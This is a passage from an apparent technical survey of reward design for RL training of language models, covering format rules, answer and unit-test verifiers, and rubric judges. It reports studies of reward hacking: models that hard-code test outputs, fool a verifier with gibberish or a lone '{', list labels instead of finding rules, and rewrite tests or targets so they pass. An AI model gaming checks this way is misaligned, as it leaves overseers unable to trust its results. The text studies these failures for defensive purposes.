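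Llama's collapse fits the worked example, since most of its early responses broke the format. Qwen's decline is harder to explain, because a penalty that rarely applies should change little. Zeng and colleagues think that rigid format rules limit exploration in general, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It also changes both the strictness of the rule and the size of the penalty, so it isn't evidence against a plain gate or a penalty of 0.1.

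Hu and colleagues successfully used a plain gate with base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their prompt asks for the answer in tags and ends with the tag that opens the reasoning, so the policy starts its response inside the required structure. Even before reinforcement learning, the models followed the format with high probability, and training with the correctness reward alone soon made them follow it nearly always. Hu and colleagues concluded that more complicated rewards were unnecessary.

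Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, settled on a strict format rule. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Under their early, looser rules, the model skipped the reasoning and guessed, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or filled the reasoning section with phrases such as "thinking process here". They tightened the rule each time they found a new workaround, until it required every tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. The final model solved 89% of the puzzles on average, up from 19%.

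This evidence comes from Xie and colleagues' account of how they revised their rule, not from a controlled comparison of a strict rule with a loose one. The tricks did occur, though, and the task helps to explain them. A puzzle with three inhabitants has only eight possible answers, so a policy that guesses without reasoning is right one time in eight. Guessing succeeds far less often on a competition problem whose answer could be any number, so a rule that forces the policy to reason has less guessing to prevent there.

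The size of the penalty does not explain why the strict rule worked for Xie and colleagues. They gave 1 for correct format and −1 for incorrect format, plus 2 for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for an unreadable one. A formatted response earns 3 if its answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, while an unformatted response without a readable answer earns −3. Formatting a wrong answer therefore gains 2.5 points, and getting it right gains another 3.5. In the worked example's group, these scores would also put the formatted wrong answer well above the mean.

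Initial compliance is a better explanation. Like Hu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues ended the prompt with the tag that opens the reasoning, and found that this made the format much easier for a base model to follow. They also chose their model partly for its compliance, rejecting Qwen2.5-Math-7B because it kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the format, even after they changed the prompt and penalised some of this behaviour. Zeng and colleagues had less room to improve Llama's compliance through the prompt, because complex prompts had made training unstable for models that follow instructions poorly.

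*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that directly compares two levels of strictness. Qwen3-4B was trained with twelve random seeds, once with the project's default verifier and once with a stricter one. Both runs for a given seed used the same stream of problems. The policies trained with the stricter verifier were 0.8 points more accurate when scored by the default verifier, with an interval from −1.9 to +3.6. Training took almost the same time with either verifier.

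In ten of the twelve pairs, accuracy under the strict verifier also differed by less than 8 points. In the other two, the policy trained with the default reward drifted into answers that passed the default check but mostly failed the strict one. Its strict accuracy ended 55 points below its partner's in one pair and 63 points below in the other. This drift appeared in 16 of the 204 evaluations of policies trained with the default reward and in none of the 204 evaluations of strictly trained policies. If a policy can already follow the format, training it with a strict verifier seems to protect against a rare failure with little downside. The experiment doesn't cover a policy like Llama-3.1-8B, which couldn't follow the format to begin with.

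### What a policy learns from format alone

To see what the format part of a reward teaches, a designer can remove the answer from the specification. A small exploratory experiment did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters that had already been through instruction training. The prompt told the model to solve a GSM8K problem step by step and put the final answer in tags. Each run used 100 training problems with eight responses per problem, and a test on 50 other problems every 20 steps. One run rewarded only the tags. Another rewarded only the answer and searched for it leniently, so the right number counted even if it appeared in the middle of the working. A third gave 70% of the weight to the answer and 30% to the format. The accuracy column takes the last number in each response as its answer:

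| Reward | Responses in the right format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Answer only, lenient | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Answer 70%, format 30% | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

The policy rewarded only for tags learned to write them every time and almost stopped solving problems. The policy rewarded only for answers mostly dropped the tags, although the prompt still included the instruction to write them. The policy trained with the combined reward improved at both, and its accuracy rose nearly as much as with the answer reward alone.

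Saturation explains part of the collapse. Once every response in a group has the right format, the group gives no update, so nothing raises accuracy again. But accuracy had already fallen to 6.0% after 20 steps, when 96.8% of responses had the right format. Most of the drop therefore happened while the policy was still learning the format, and saturation only kept accuracy from recovering.

These numbers come from a single run per reward, on a very small model, and the format-only run used different hardware from the other two. Another seed might give a milder collapse. Models did not always lose the tags under the answer-only reward. In a preliminary run with that reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's format compliance rose from 23.0% to 39.8%.

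A larger set of experiments found the opposite effect. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded models for putting a valid mathematical expression in a box, whether or not it was the right answer. For about 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as it did with a reward for correct answers, and by then it had made roughly 85% of its total gain. After that the format-only policy stopped improving, and 100 steps of training brought almost nothing more. The same comparison on other models gives these averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

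| Model | Untrained | Format only | Correct answers | Format-only gain as a share of the gain from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B, based on Mistral | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

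Small differences in the table mean little. One of the three benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 1.1 points. The results from other model families matter because even random rewards can raise the scores of some Qwen models. In the Llama and Mistral models, format alone produced only about half of the gain.

Xin and colleagues then added points for responses of moderate length. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.8, above the 53.0 it had reached with correct answers. The Llama-based model scored 35.7, still below the 38.7 it had reached with correct answers. The researchers expect the method to help only if the base model is already strong at the task.

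The conditional advantage described in the previous section can explain both these gains and the collapse of the small model. A format-only reward makes formatted responses more common, so accuracy should rise if those responses start out more accurate than average and fall if they start out less accurate. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B often repeated itself after reaching an answer, for example by writing several boxes in a row, and this stopped within 15 steps of training. When it wrote a single valid box, it had probably finished its solution cleanly. In the small experiment, the reward accepted any text between tags, and skipping the working may have been the quickest way to produce them. This explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody measured the conditional advantage in either experiment, but a designer could test it with little compute on responses from the untrained model.

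### When a format bonus takes over on hard problems

Most specifications reward both format and correctness, and the balance between them shifts with the difficulty of the problem. An appendix of *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives when the format part wins. Let a right answer earn a, a wrong answer in the right format earn b, and everything else earn c. Only formatted answers can count as right, so the rule is a gate with a bonus. If the policy writes a right answer with probability P_right and a formatted one with probability P_format, its expected reward is

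E[R] = c + (a − b) P_right + (b − c) P_format

Training raises this sum by changing the two probabilities. The update direction is

(a − b) P_right d_right + (b − c) P_format d_format

where d_right is the direction that makes reasoning with a right answer more likely, and d_format is the direction that makes reasoning with a formatted answer more likely. Each direction counts in proportion to how often the policy already succeeds at it. On a hard problem with an easy format, P_right is small and P_format is large, so the policy moves toward whatever reasoning leads to a well-formed answer.

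Suppose the policy formats half of its responses correctly and solves the problem 2% of the time. With a penalty of −1 for bad format, fixing the format and correcting the answer are each worth 1 point. The weights are then 0.02 for correctness and 0.5 for format, a ratio of 1 to 25. With a format bonus of 0.1 instead, the weights are 0.02 and 0.05, so format still has the larger weight. At the same formatting rate and bonus, correctness gets the larger weight only once the policy solves the problem more than 5% of the time.

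Giving wrong answers a negative reward doesn't prevent this if the reward for unformatted answers falls by the same amount, because the formula depends only on the differences a − b and b − c. With levels of 1, −1 and −1.1, for example, a formatted wrong answer still earns 0.1 more than an unformatted answer.

The derivation uses plain expected rewards, but GRPO makes the problem worse because it rescales rewards by their standard deviation within each group. At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Nearly all of these contain both formatted and unformatted responses, and in those groups a format bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 1. So about 84% of all groups train the policy only on format.

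The appendix also derives a correction that divides each part of the reward by how often the policy currently earns it. A trainer can estimate both frequencies from each batch of responses. In the example, a right answer would earn 1/0.02 = 50 points and the right format 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the two directions would have weights of 1 and 0.1 however hard the problem is. The appendix does not test this correction. With so few right answers, the estimate of 2% would be very noisy, and a batch with no right answers would require dividing by zero.

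Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran into the same imbalance while training a model to reason in Greek. Their specification gave no credit for correctness if a response reached the length limit before it was finished. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 90% of responses did, so hardly any could earn the correctness reward, and the policy learned only to finish in time and use the right format. The problems were hard only because the limit was too tight, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos raised it to 1,536 tokens for the actual experiment.

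A format bonus can also make training reward a misleading way to compare policies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for models that answer questions with a search engine. One reward requires an exact match with the reference answer, another gives partial credit for shared words, and a third adds a floor of 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers. At the first measurement, all three policies matched 4.5% to 4.8% of answers exactly, but their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. In one run of each, the policy with the format floor later reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. The other two peaked at 21.6% and 21.9%, so the floor did little visible harm to exact matching during training.

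Once the policy always uses the right format, the format bonus still adds a constant to the reported reward but no longer competes with the reward for correctness.

### How much of a gain is format

A strict rule causes a similar problem for measurement. If the same strict extractor is used for the training reward and the test score, a policy can raise its score by learning to put answers it could already produce where the extractor can find them.

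The experiment with the half-billion-parameter model included an audit of three extractors. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 500 responses and identified the final answer in each. To check this judge, the experimenter labelled 50 responses by hand. The two agreed on 48, and both disagreements came from mistakes in the hand labels. By the judge's reading, 140 of the 500 responses were right. *Precision* is the share of credited responses that were right, and *recall* is the share of right responses that received credit:

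| Extractor | Right, credited | Wrong, credited | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, right number anywhere | 135 | 57 | 70.3% | 96.4% |
| Last number in the response | 128 | 5 | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Strict, answer tags only | 44 | 2 | 95.7% | 31.4% |

The strict extractor almost never credited a wrong answer, but it missed more than two thirds of the right ones because the model often left out the tags. The lenient extractor missed few right answers but credited 57 wrong responses, since the right number can easily appear in the working even when the final answer is wrong. Taking the last number was the most accurate method on these problems.

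In this experiment, the reward with the highest J produced the lowest-scoring policy. J, the measure from the previous section, is the credit rate of right responses minus that of wrong ones. It is 0.90 for the last number, 0.81 for the lenient extractor and 0.31 for the strict one. The experimenter trained one policy with each reward and had the judge grade their answers to 50 test problems. The policy trained on the last number scored 32%, the lenient one 46% and the strict one 48%, while the untrained model scored 46%.

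The evidence is too weak to conclude that the most accurate extractor produces the worst policy. A score near 46% on 50 problems has a margin of about 14 points either way, and each extractor had only one run. The order also changed with the method of testing. These scores come from responses in which the model always picked its most probable next word. When responses were sampled randomly, as in training, and graded on their last number, the lenient policy scored 34.3%, the last-number policy 32.5% and the strict policy 28.2%. The seed can also affect scores. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one of their imitation-training runs with only the seed changed, its score on 1,000 questions moved by up to 7.7 points.

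The strict run is a clear example of an apparent gain in mathematics. Accuracy measured by its own extractor rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but the share of responses with answer tags also rose, from 41.7% to 89.0%. Accuracy among tagged responses rose from about 24% to about 30%. If it had stayed at 24%, the additional tags alone would have raised the score to about 21%, which is roughly two thirds of the gain. The judge, which did not need the tags, measured an improvement of one problem in 50.

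Larger models show the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short GRPO training on GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points under strict extraction but by only 3 points under lenient extraction. The habit of writing the answer in the expected place carried over to the new benchmark much better than any skill in mathematics did. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives an example from science questions, in which the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B)" and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but an extractor that looks only for a box would mark only the second as correct. Scoring the model before and after training with both a strict and a lenient extractor is an easy way to separate gains in formatting from gains in skill.

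### Format as the goal of training

Sometimes the format is itself worth learning, because another program has to read the answer or a user has to find it. This was true for Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who first taught several models to reason in Greek by having them imitate example solutions. Their Qwen-based model then left out the requested answer line in 24% of its responses and put the answer in the reasoning section in 3.5%.

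They then trained it with GRPO and a reward that programs could compute, with terms for a correct answer, the answer line and finishing within the length limit. Missing answer lines fell from 24% to 2.5% and misplaced answers from 3.5% to zero. Before training, they had committed to claiming success only if missing answer lines fell below 10% and misplaced answers to at most 1.5%. A control run with random rewards left both rates essentially unchanged, so the reward specification, not training alone, had repaired the format. The model still reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions, even though the accuracy reward gave no incentive to do so.

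To guard against empty reasoning, their format rule let a response earn points for its behaviour only if the reasoning contained an intermediate value other than the final answer. This check is close to what Xie and colleagues wanted when they required genuine reasoning, and a pattern that only counts tags can't make it. It makes empty reasoning harder to get rewarded but doesn't rule it out, since a policy could still learn to write a meaningless intermediate number.

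A designer can also teach the format by imitation before reinforcement learning starts, so that a strict gate no longer rejects most correct answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos added examples that end with the proper answer line to the training mix for a model based on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS. These examples made up 2% of the mix, and the share of responses missing the line fell from 70% to 26%. But imitation can also lower the final score. When Zeng and colleagues first trained Mistral-Small-24B on short written solutions, the model started reinforcement learning with a higher score than it did without this step but ended with a lower one, and the shortfall grew with the amount of imitation.

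The source of the examples seems to matter. Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ready-made solutions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 61.7% to 51.3%. When they trained it only on its own correctly formatted responses, accuracy rose to 71.3%, about the same as the 70.1% it reached with GRPO and a format reward. Training on its own responses taught the model where to put the answer without also training it to copy someone else's reasoning.

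## Checking answers and programs automatically

A verifier extracts the final answer or program from a response and then checks whether it is correct. For mathematics, it usually compares the answer with a reference solution. For programming, it uses a few *unit tests*, each of which runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. Both methods follow fixed rules, but answer comparison tends to err by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs.

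An answer checker accepts a response only if it can confirm that the answer equals the reference. It rejects correct answers that it can't match, so most of its errors are false negatives. A test suite accepts any program that passes all its tests, even if the program has mistakes that the tests don't cover, so most of its errors are false positives.

### One example of each error

One problem in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 of the n corners. A model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is equal, but a rule-based verifier marked it wrong. The verifier also rejected 45° where the reference was π/4. A programmer could add a rule for each of these cases,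 but a correct answer can be written in infinitely many ways.

For programs, suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list, and the verifier runs three tests:

```
second_largest([3, 1, 2])   should return 2
second_largest([5, 9, 7])   should return 7
second_largest([10, 4, 8])  should return 8

Correct:       return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
Mistaken:      return sorted(xs)[1]
Special-cased: return {(3,1,2): 2, (5,9,7): 7, (10,4,8): 8}[tuple(xs)]
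```

All three programs pass. The mistaken one sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the second item, which is the second-largest number only because every test list has three items. The special-cased one looks up the expected outputs instead of computing them. Both would fail a fourth test with the list [1, 2, 3, 4], since the mistaken program returns 2 instead of 3 and the special-cased one crashes.

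The two wrong programs pose different risks in training. A policy can write the mistaken program without knowing the tests, but the mistake earns a reward only on this problem. The policy has to know the tests to write the special-cased program, but if prompts show them, special-casing works on every problem.

Widely used test suites have gaps like this. Gupta and Joshi cite an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. With the added tests, models' pass rates fell by as much as 29%.

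### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based verifiers reject correct answers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, had models answer them, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the responses as right or wrong. Its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The team then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on the responses of a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Almost everything the verifiers accepted was correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct responses, depending on the verifier and the data. On general science questions, where answers are less uniform, they accepted 35% to 58% of the correct responses.

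The rules also missed more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the harder problems, and the answers to those problems are more complicated to compare. A verifier that is adequate early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only rejected responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer problems from the Big-Math collection and kept 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models regraded these, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. A hand check of 200 of them found one mistake.

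The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which can be high even when the false negative rate is low. If 90 of 100 responses are correct and the verifier rejects 7% of those, it makes 6.3 mistaken rejections and at most 10 justified ones, so at least 39% of its rejections are mistaken. Xu and colleagues' audit is therefore compatible with the much smaller error rates that Huang and colleagues found on mathematics.

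The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. The rejections also reduced the training signal. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. On the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but every response scored 0, so it learned nothing from them.

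### A language model as a fallback

Both teams kept the rules and added a small language model that checks only the answers the rules reject. This limits the extra computation and keeps the rules' acceptances, which are reliable. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer "True" or "False" without writing out reasoning. It added about 6% to the computation needed for training.

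They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems on which Prime Verifier was known to reject correct answers. The model averaged 54.5% over four benchmarks when trained with TinyV as a fallback, and 51.8% when trained with Prime Verifier alone. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, a set of 250 problems that the team chose because their answers are hard to check. The score there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the average of the other three rose by only 0.2 points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average of those three rose by 1.6 points. Prime Verifier also graded these three benchmarks, and it marks correct answers wrong when it can't parse them, so the scores may understate the improvement.

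Huang and colleagues compared several fallback models by training Qwen2.5-7B with each. In the table, precision and recall describe the rule and the fallback together on fixed responses to problems from the training collection. The last two columns give the trained policy's scores:

| Fallback after the rule | Precision | Recall | Six-benchmark average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | 15.3 |
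| Reasoning model, 1.5B, untrained for checking | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| The same model, fine-tuned for checking | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| xVerify, 3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | not reported | 21.7 |

Adding the untrained fallback raised the average by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. The benefit was larger where the rule missed more correct answers. On science questions, where the rule alone recognised 47% of correct answers, the best fallback raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most in training when the answers are hard to check.

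The fine-tuned fallback had almost the same precision and recall as the untrained one, but training with it ruined the policy. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while the oracle reward fell steeply. GPT-4o assigned the oracle reward on 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the fallback accepted both. The collapse doesn't appear in the table because the table shows each run's best checkpoint. In the science experiment, even the best checkpoint scored 35.9%, below the untrained policy's 36.4%.

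Measuring precision on a fixed set of responses couldn't have revealed this weakness. The responses came from an ordinary reasoning model, which presumably seldom answers with a single bracket, and the policy began giving such answers only because they earned rewards.

Huang and colleagues then tested each fallback with 13 kinds of nonsense and manipulation. The fine-tuned model accepted "empty" symbols such as the bracket 29.5% of the time, and the untrained one 23.6%. The untrained model accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned one, but the policy trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the flaw. Chance may also explain the result, since there was only one run for each verifier.

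xVerify resisted nearly all of these tricks. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, had trained a family of such models on 43,204 labelled responses to judge whole answers, including multiple-choice and short-text ones. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, classified 96.9% of test responses correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, the rule in the table above. Much of that gap comes from question types that Math-Verify doesn't handle. On mathematics alone the figures were 94.6% and 86.7%.

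This accuracy made little difference in training. With the 3-billion-parameter xVerify as the fallback, the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% with the untrained fallback. A difference of 1.3 points on 30 problems could easily be chance. On the responses that the rule had rejected, xVerify had a precision of 84%, against 70% for the untrained fallback, and a recall of 65%, against 50%. But the rule had already accepted 93.5% of the correct responses, so the better fallback raised the recall of the whole system by less than one point. general-verifier found even more of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, but the policy trained with it did no better.

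xVerify's main advantage was stability. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, and accuracy was still at its highest at the end. xVerify gives a verdict directly, whereas the fine-tuned fallback first writes out its reasoning, which text in the response can steer. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of the direct kind for this reason, though their evidence from training is a single run.

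### Leaky tests that left learning almost unchanged

The usual problem with test suites is that wrong programs pass. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such errors affect training in a preregistered experiment, with the main comparison and the criterion for judging it fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems from the Python collection MBPP. One group of runs earned rewards for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The setup was otherwise the same, with 400 steps and five random seeds for each group.

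The policies trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward. On 292 new problems, with both groups graded by the larger kind of test suite, they scored 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points.

However, training raised scores on new problems by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either group, so a loss of 0.74 points would still be a considerable part of that gain. The larger test suites also contain errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that only 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an input the task didn't allow or a time limit. The experiment therefore compared a lenient suite with one that is sometimes too strict, which may hide part of the benefit of accurate tests.

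Zhang also predicted before training which problems would have tests that reward wrong programs. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang ran both test suites on them. A problem's *leakiness* is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the additional ones. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. On the 77 training problems with some leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. About half of all the rewarded programs that failed the additional tests came from 18 problems, so a designer could repair much of a suite by correcting the tests for a few problems.

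The policies did not learn to exploit the leaks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share did not grow in two other small models either, including when Zhang trained them for 800 steps. On the problem with the most persistent leak, the 55 truly wrong programs were all different. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistakes, so training with the weak tests had left existing errors uncorrected without introducing new ones.

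### A checker that taught models to list labels

A weak checker had a much larger effect in Helff, Delfosse and colleagues' *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). The policy gets a description of some trains and their cars, along with a label for each train, eastbound or westbound. It has to find a rule that explains the labels. With two trains, the task could look like this:

```
train0 has a red car and goes east.
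train1 has a blue car and goes west.

Rule:  a train goes east if it has a red car.
List:  train0 goes east.
```

The basic checker applies the policy's output to the given trains and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. Both the rule and the list pass, although the list does not explain the labels and could not be used to label a third train.

The stricter checker renames the trains and cars before it applies the output, so train0 might become t1, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule still gives the right label, because t1 has a red car. The list fails because it doesn't mention t1. Renaming doesn't change the result for any rule that relies only on the trains' properties, but it misses some shortcuts. A policy could describe each eastbound train separately by its combination of colours and lengths, and that description would still pass. Testing the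 rule on new trains would be a stronger check.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the basic checker and one with the stricter checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. For the copy trained with the basic checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the basic score kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the two scores stayed close throughout. There was only one run per checker, but the gap was large and appeared only under the more lenient reward.

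The team found the same behavior in other developers' models. On the 250 hardest tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave 184 outputs that passed only the basic checker, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort gave 59, and GPT-4o gave none. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. A more informative comparison is between two open models, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, a version with more reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 never took the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1 took it on 13 of 1,000 tasks.

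### Tests that the model can edit

A policy that can change the tests doesn't need to find a gap in them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment where the policy must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One file holds the numbers and the target, another holds the test, and the policy can rewrite both. The reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. A separate check, never used to train the policy, compares the answer with the original problem.

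With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six models improved at the real task, although they could have edited the files at any time.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained models that hadn't cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these solutions contained edited tests or similar tricks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a problem. After imitation the models almost never cheated, but some started to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems, nearly always by making the test return "True", and later cheated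 on other programming problems too. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same solutions, hardly ever cheated.

Removing the cheating solutions before the imitation step kept cheating near zero and gave the best performance on the real task. The team also tried deducting points during reinforcement learning whenever the policy tampered with a file, which a program can detect by comparing the files before and after. This kept cheating below 20% and let accuracy recover. Written instructions not to touch the tests also reduced cheating, but accuracy collapsed. Storing the tests where the policy can't write is the more direct precaution, and Khalifa and colleagues also recommend it.

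### Why similar errors had different effects

All three checkers rewarded wrong work, but they differed in how many problems a single trick worked on. Most of the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were like the mistaken program for the second-largest number, which earns no reward on other problems. In contrast, a list of labels earns full reward on every train puzzle, and a rewritten test passes for any set of numbers.

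The incentive to list labels is stronger on harder problems. Listing labels earns the same reward as finding the real rule, so a policy gains from it only when it can't find the rule. Across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 of 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels.

How often a model tries the trick at the start also matters, as it did in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Editing the test would have worked on every Countdown problem, but most models didn't start doing it until they had seen a few examples.

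The comparison between these studies isn't controlled, because Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, Helff and colleagues' had 7 billion, and the tasks differed. A larger model trained on leaky tests might discover a trick that works on many programming problems. Special-casing the tests is an obvious candidate if the prompts show them. A designer can make that trick useless by rewarding programs only for passing tests that the policy hasn't seen.

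### Tests that reject correct programs

Test suites can also be too strict. Suppose the tests for a program that finds the second-largest number require the error message "need two values" for an empty list, but this requirement is not in the task description. A correct program with a different message fails. If one response guesses the message, the update reinforces a guess about the tests along with the programming.

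SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model has to fix reported problems in real software projects. Each fix has to pass some tests that failed before it was made and others that check whether the rest of the program still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the original tests as often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem. OpenAI produced the "Verified" version to correct such faults.

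SWE-bench Verified still had many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI picked tasks on which a faulty test was a likely reason for failure. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. A model that failed all of those tasks and solved everything else would score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could have caused most of the best model's failures.

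On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too, using an automated process that searches failed attempts for signs of a faulty test.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests. They conclude that whether a verifier tends to be too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks and who built it. A designer therefore has to measure both kinds of error for each verifier.

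### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof seems to avoid both problems if the original problem is translated correctly into a formal statement. In Lean, a small, carefully built program called the *kernel* checks every step of the policy's proof. Unlike passing a test suite, a valid proof establishes the statement for all the numbers it concerns. But a person or another model has to do the translation, and the kernel can't check it.

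A mistake in the translation can make a statement trivially true. Suppose someone means to write about integers below zero but declares n as a natural number:

```
theorem example_one (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 2 = 7
```

If a theorem assumes that a natural number is below zero, its condition never holds, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of any conclusion. A policy that proves such a theorem earns a reward without doing the intended mathematics. It could even learn to look for contradictory conditions first, which would earn a reward on every statement with this fault.

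Other mistakes turn a true claim into a formal statement that can't be proved. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The identity (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for a = 2 and b = 3, because 2 − 3 is 0 and the left side equals 3. If the kernel is sound, every attempt to prove such a statement scores 0, and the policy learns nothing from it.

Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them confirmed by a mechanical proof. Some of the statements were trivially true, others were impossible to prove, and some of the surrounding software had loopholes. Their survey also describes a system that automatically translates a model's answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5%, meaning that 15.5% of the answers it accepted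 were wrong.

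## Writing criteria for model judges

Many requests have no reference solution, and no test suite could check the responses. For example, a good reply to someone with a nosebleed can take many forms. For such requests, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model called the *judge* decides which criteria a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that rubrics draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality and give more weight to more important criteria. It also recommends criteria that a judge can check separately.

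### How a rubric becomes a reward

Every criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns a verdict v of 1 if the response does what the criterion describes and 0 if it doesn't. HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, combines the verdicts on K criteria as

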